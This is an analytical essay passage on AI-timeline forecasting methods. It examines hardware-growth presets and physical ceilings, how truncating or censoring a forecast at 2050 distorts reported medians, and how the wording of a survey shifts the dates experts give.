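These years are a reconstruction, and the evidence for it is mixed. In its favour, it implies that a dollar would buy about 10^8.7 operations per second in 2014, close to the roughly 10^8.8 instructions per second in the data that AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* reports. The agreement could be partly luck, since an instruction and an operation may not be the same amount of work.

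Moore's preset fits poorly. The middle of his range is 2020, but the reconstruction gives a median of 2015 and only a 5% chance of a date after 2020. A different doubling time doesn't solve this. Hardware would have to double every year to move Moore's median to 2020 while keeping Gelsinger's at 2029, and Kurzweil's median would then be 2043. With a doubling time of two years, Kurzweil's median would be 2058, but Moore's would be 2011.

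Kurzweil's median is therefore far too early on any of these assumptions. He made the claim in 2001, so a century of falling costs would last until at least 2101. At 18 months per doubling, that would give a ceiling of about 10^26, ten orders of magnitude above the preset.

It is unclear why the developers chose such a low figure. They may have had Kurzweil's other predictions in mind. Fisher and Severini note in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that he expects the Singularity in the mid-2040s and describes it as the fusion of human and artificial intelligence. But under the question's terms, users had to assume that nothing so disruptive would happen first, so his prediction wouldn't justify an end year near 2051.

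The 2050 cutoff matters only if AI needs a lot of computing power per dollar. If a project needs 10^12 operations per second per dollar, hardware will almost certainly be good enough eventually under Kurzweil's preset, compared with about a 31% chance under Gelsinger's. If it needs 10^18, the chance under Kurzweil's preset is only about 2%, although a century of growth would reach that level in about 2060. Even with a century of growth, hardware wouldn't reach 10^21 until about 2075, so the model, which ends in 2070, wouldn't show it either way.

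Users might not have noticed the problem. Rayhawk and colleagues wanted people to be able to rely on experts for subjects they didn't know well. In their example, a user named Bob knows little about nuclear risk and accepts the experts' consensus on it. If Bob had relied on Kurzweil's hardware preset in the same way, he would have entered a view Kurzweil didn't hold. The FAQ also warns that people who start from a default answer usually adjust it too little.

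### When hardware would reach each ceiling

There would be good reason to end growth in a forecast at 2050 if hardware would reach a physical or engineering limit that year. The table gives the year when hardware would reach various limits, counting from 2025.

| Ceiling | Improvement | Doubling every two years | Doubling every three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon, operations per joule | 200-fold | 2040 | 2048 |
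| *GATE*, operations per dollar | 100,000-fold | 2058 | 2075 |
| Cotra, operations per dollar | Millionfold | 2065 | 2085 |
| Erasure limit, operations per joule | 6.5 orders of magnitude | 2068 | 2090 |

The last row uses Forethought's estimate of the room left before irreversible computers reach the Landauer limit. Several of the other estimates start from early-2020s hardware, so the dates could be a few years too late. The dates also assume steady growth until hardware reaches the ceiling. If growth slowed gradually, the last part would take much longer.

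Both doubling times have some support. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* reports that the speed of graphics chips has doubled roughly every two years. Ho and colleagues put the doubling time for operations per joule since 2000 at 2.7 years, which is closer to three. Computing power per dollar has sometimes grown faster than either rate. In the data that AI Impacts reports, it grew tenfold every four years between 2000 and 2014, doubling about every 14 months.

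In 2009, Levitin estimated that computers would take 75 to 80 years to reach the quantum speed limit, which means 2084–2089. This limit is on speed rather than energy or price, so it is a coincidence that these dates are close to the one for the erasure limit.

No physical limit corresponds specifically to 2050. The closest dates are for silicon chips, which would reach their efficiency limit in about 2048 at the slower rate. Frank estimates that their wires would approach the width of an atom between about 2040 and 2050. Neither limit applies to computing in general.

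A 2050 cutoff also doesn't set a particular ceiling until the forecaster chooses a growth rate. Between 2025 and 2050, hardware would improve about 320-fold if it doubled every three years, 5,800-fold if it doubled every two years and 100,000-fold if it doubled every 18 months. With two-year doubling, a forecaster who chose 2050 to represent either the silicon limit or the erasure limit would get the wrong ceiling, because a 5,800-fold improvement is 29 times more than silicon is likely to allow but less than 1/500 of the erasure limit.

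### Truncation and censoring

A cutoff can either censor or truncate a forecast. Censoring keeps the probability beyond the cutoff but combines it into a single figure, such as a 60% chance that AI arrives after 2050 or never. Truncation removes that probability and scales up the rest to total 100%.

Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, a 30% chance between 2050 and 2100, and a 30% chance later or never. The medians in the table come from spreading the 40% evenly over 2026 to 2050 and the next 30% evenly over 2050 to 2100.

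| Treatment | Chance by 2050 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Full forecast | 40% | 2067 |
| Censored at 2050 | 40% | After 2050 |
| Truncated at 2100 | 57% | 2047 |
| Truncated at 2050 | 100% | 2038 |

Truncating the forecast at 2050 moves the median 29 years earlier, although the forecaster's beliefs haven't changed. The truncated forecast still describes this person's view fairly if it includes the condition, as in "If AI arrives by 2050, it will probably arrive before 2038." But a headline that gives only "2038" would imply that the forecaster expects AI much sooner than they do.

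This happens with real forecasts. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports a median expert date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), assuming it arrives before 2100. The experts' median chance of its arriving before 2100 was 80%. Half of that is 40%, so they gave AGI roughly a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, the same as the forecaster above. This is approximate because medians of different questions don't always combine exactly. Without the condition, the median date would be later than 2050. A forecast that stopped at 2050 would leave out half the probability of AGI this century.

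A survey that accepts no answer after 2050 causes a different problem, because it makes late answers earlier. Suppose five people would answer 2035, 2040, 2060, 2090 and 2150. If the last three have to enter 2050, the average falls from 2075 to 2045 and the median falls from 2060 to 2050. If fewer than half of the answers were beyond the limit, the median would be unaffected, but the average would still be too early.

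Twenty-six technology experts surveyed in 2005 gave a median date of 2085 for AI that could functionally replicate a human brain, according to AI Impacts, a research group that collects such surveys. If the form had accepted nothing after 2050, at least half of them would have had to answer 2050. The published median would then have been 35 years earlier than their actual median, but it would have looked like an ordinary prediction.

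An option for late answers prevents this, though it still doesn't record how late the predicted dates are. AI Impacts also lists an informal poll at a 2006 conference in which 41% of respondents said AI would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. We can't tell from their answers whether they meant 2060 or 2500. The difference would matter a lot to anyone using the poll to decide how long hardware has to keep improving.

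### How the format of a question changes the answer

The wording of a question can shift a forecast even when the survey accepts any answer. In the same group's later surveys of AI researchers, some people gave the year by which they thought AI had a certain probability of arriving, such as 50%, while others gave the probability that it would arrive within a certain number of years. If people had consistent beliefs, both versions would give the same distribution, but asking about fixed years has tended to give later dates.

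A cutoff can therefore change answers as well as hide them. A survey that fixes the year, by asking only for the chance of AI by 2050, may get more cautious answers than one that asks for the year when AI becomes 50% likely. Two groups with the same beliefs could then appear to disagree because they were asked different questions.

Asking for the year has its own problem, because some people have no year to give. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will never arrive can't name a year by which it is 90% likely. If the form requires one, they will have to make one up, and the survey will report a date they don't believe.

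Breaking a forecast into parts can change the result much more, as it did when Hadshar put the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model. The FAQ for The Uncertain Future recommends making both a direct estimate and one from parts, because a large difference shows that at least one is wrong. It doesn't assume that the estimate from parts is better. A direct estimate may use information that the separate questions leave out, or the forecaster may have combined the parts badly.

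### Reasons to stop a forecast

One good argument for a cutoff is that models become less reliable over time, as conditions change from those that produced the past trend. Fisher and Severini describe an extreme case. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams applied the doubling rate of coal extraction to technology in general, and eventually to human thought. He predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. A cutoff a few decades after he made the forecast would have removed little of use to readers.

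Fisher and Severini argue that the right time frame for predictions is one of three basic questions that divide people who expect AI to transform society from those who don't. The other two are whether intelligence can exist outside biology and what path technology will follow. They consider these disagreements largely non-technical. If they are right, a forecaster who chooses 2050 or 2100 as the last year of a forecast is taking a position in the debate, and more data on chips won't settle which year is better.

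Another argument is that business as usual may end before the cutoff. The Uncertain Future stops when human-level AI arrives, partly by definition and partly because its developers believed such AI would transform the world. They pointed out that people could copy an AI mind along with everything it had learned, and that AI might design smarter AI. After that, a curve based on human engineers and budgets would no longer apply. A nuclear war could also make the curve irrelevant.

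The chance of such a disruption adds up over time. If it is 1% a year from 2026, the chance of avoiding one is 79% until 2050, 64% until 2070 and 48% until 2100. A forecast for 2100 that assumes business as usual would then rest on an assumption slightly more likely to fail than to hold.

This argument supports stopping the model at the disruption rather than at a fixed date. If 2051 comes without advanced AI or a catastrophe, the ordinary forces that improve hardware will still operate, and a forecast for that situation will still be useful. People also want to know when the disruption will happen. Stopping in 2050 because AI will probably have arrived by then assumes the answer that the forecast is supposed to provide.

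The argument about reliability is stronger, but it supports widening a forecast's range more than cutting the forecast off at 2050. A model that can't distinguish 2070 from 2090 may still place 30% of the probability after 2050. Leaving out that 30% makes the forecast look more certain about the period the forecaster knows least about.

### Keeping a cutoff without hiding probability

A forecaster who reports dates only up to 2050 can still state how much probability falls after that year, and should separate "later" from "never" where possible. The earlier example from The Uncertain Future gave AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2070. The remaining 50% divides as follows.

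| Reason there is no AI by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI is impossible in principle | 10% |
| AI is possible, but hardware is not good enough | 27% |
| Hardware is good enough, but neuroscience is not ready | 13% |

The 27% could be divided further into cases where hardware is still improving towards the required level and cases where the ceiling is below that level. A reader who thinks the ceiling is too pessimistic could then see how much of the forecast depends on it.

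Surveys can do the same by offering separate boxes for "after 2100" and "never". If a survey asks for a date on the condition that AI arrives by some year, the published median should come with that condition and its probability. Readers can work out from the Forecasting Research Institute's 80% that the experts' median of 2050 corresponds to roughly a 40% chance of AI by that year.

A forecaster whose model includes an end to hardware growth should choose a ceiling and a growth rate, then calculate the year from them. If the only available estimate is a year, the forecaster should state the ceiling it implies, so that readers can compare it with the limits for silicon and for erasing information. The forecaster should also show the result for an end year ten years later, since the extra decade alone can raise the ceiling 100-fold.

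Rerunning the forecast with a later cutoff can show what the cutoff does. If it affects only reporting, moving it from 2050 to 2100 will not change the chance of AI by 2040. If that chance falls, the model was probably truncating the forecast at 2050 and scaling up the remaining probabilities. If the chance rises, the cutoff was probably also limiting hardware growth, and slowing it before 2040.
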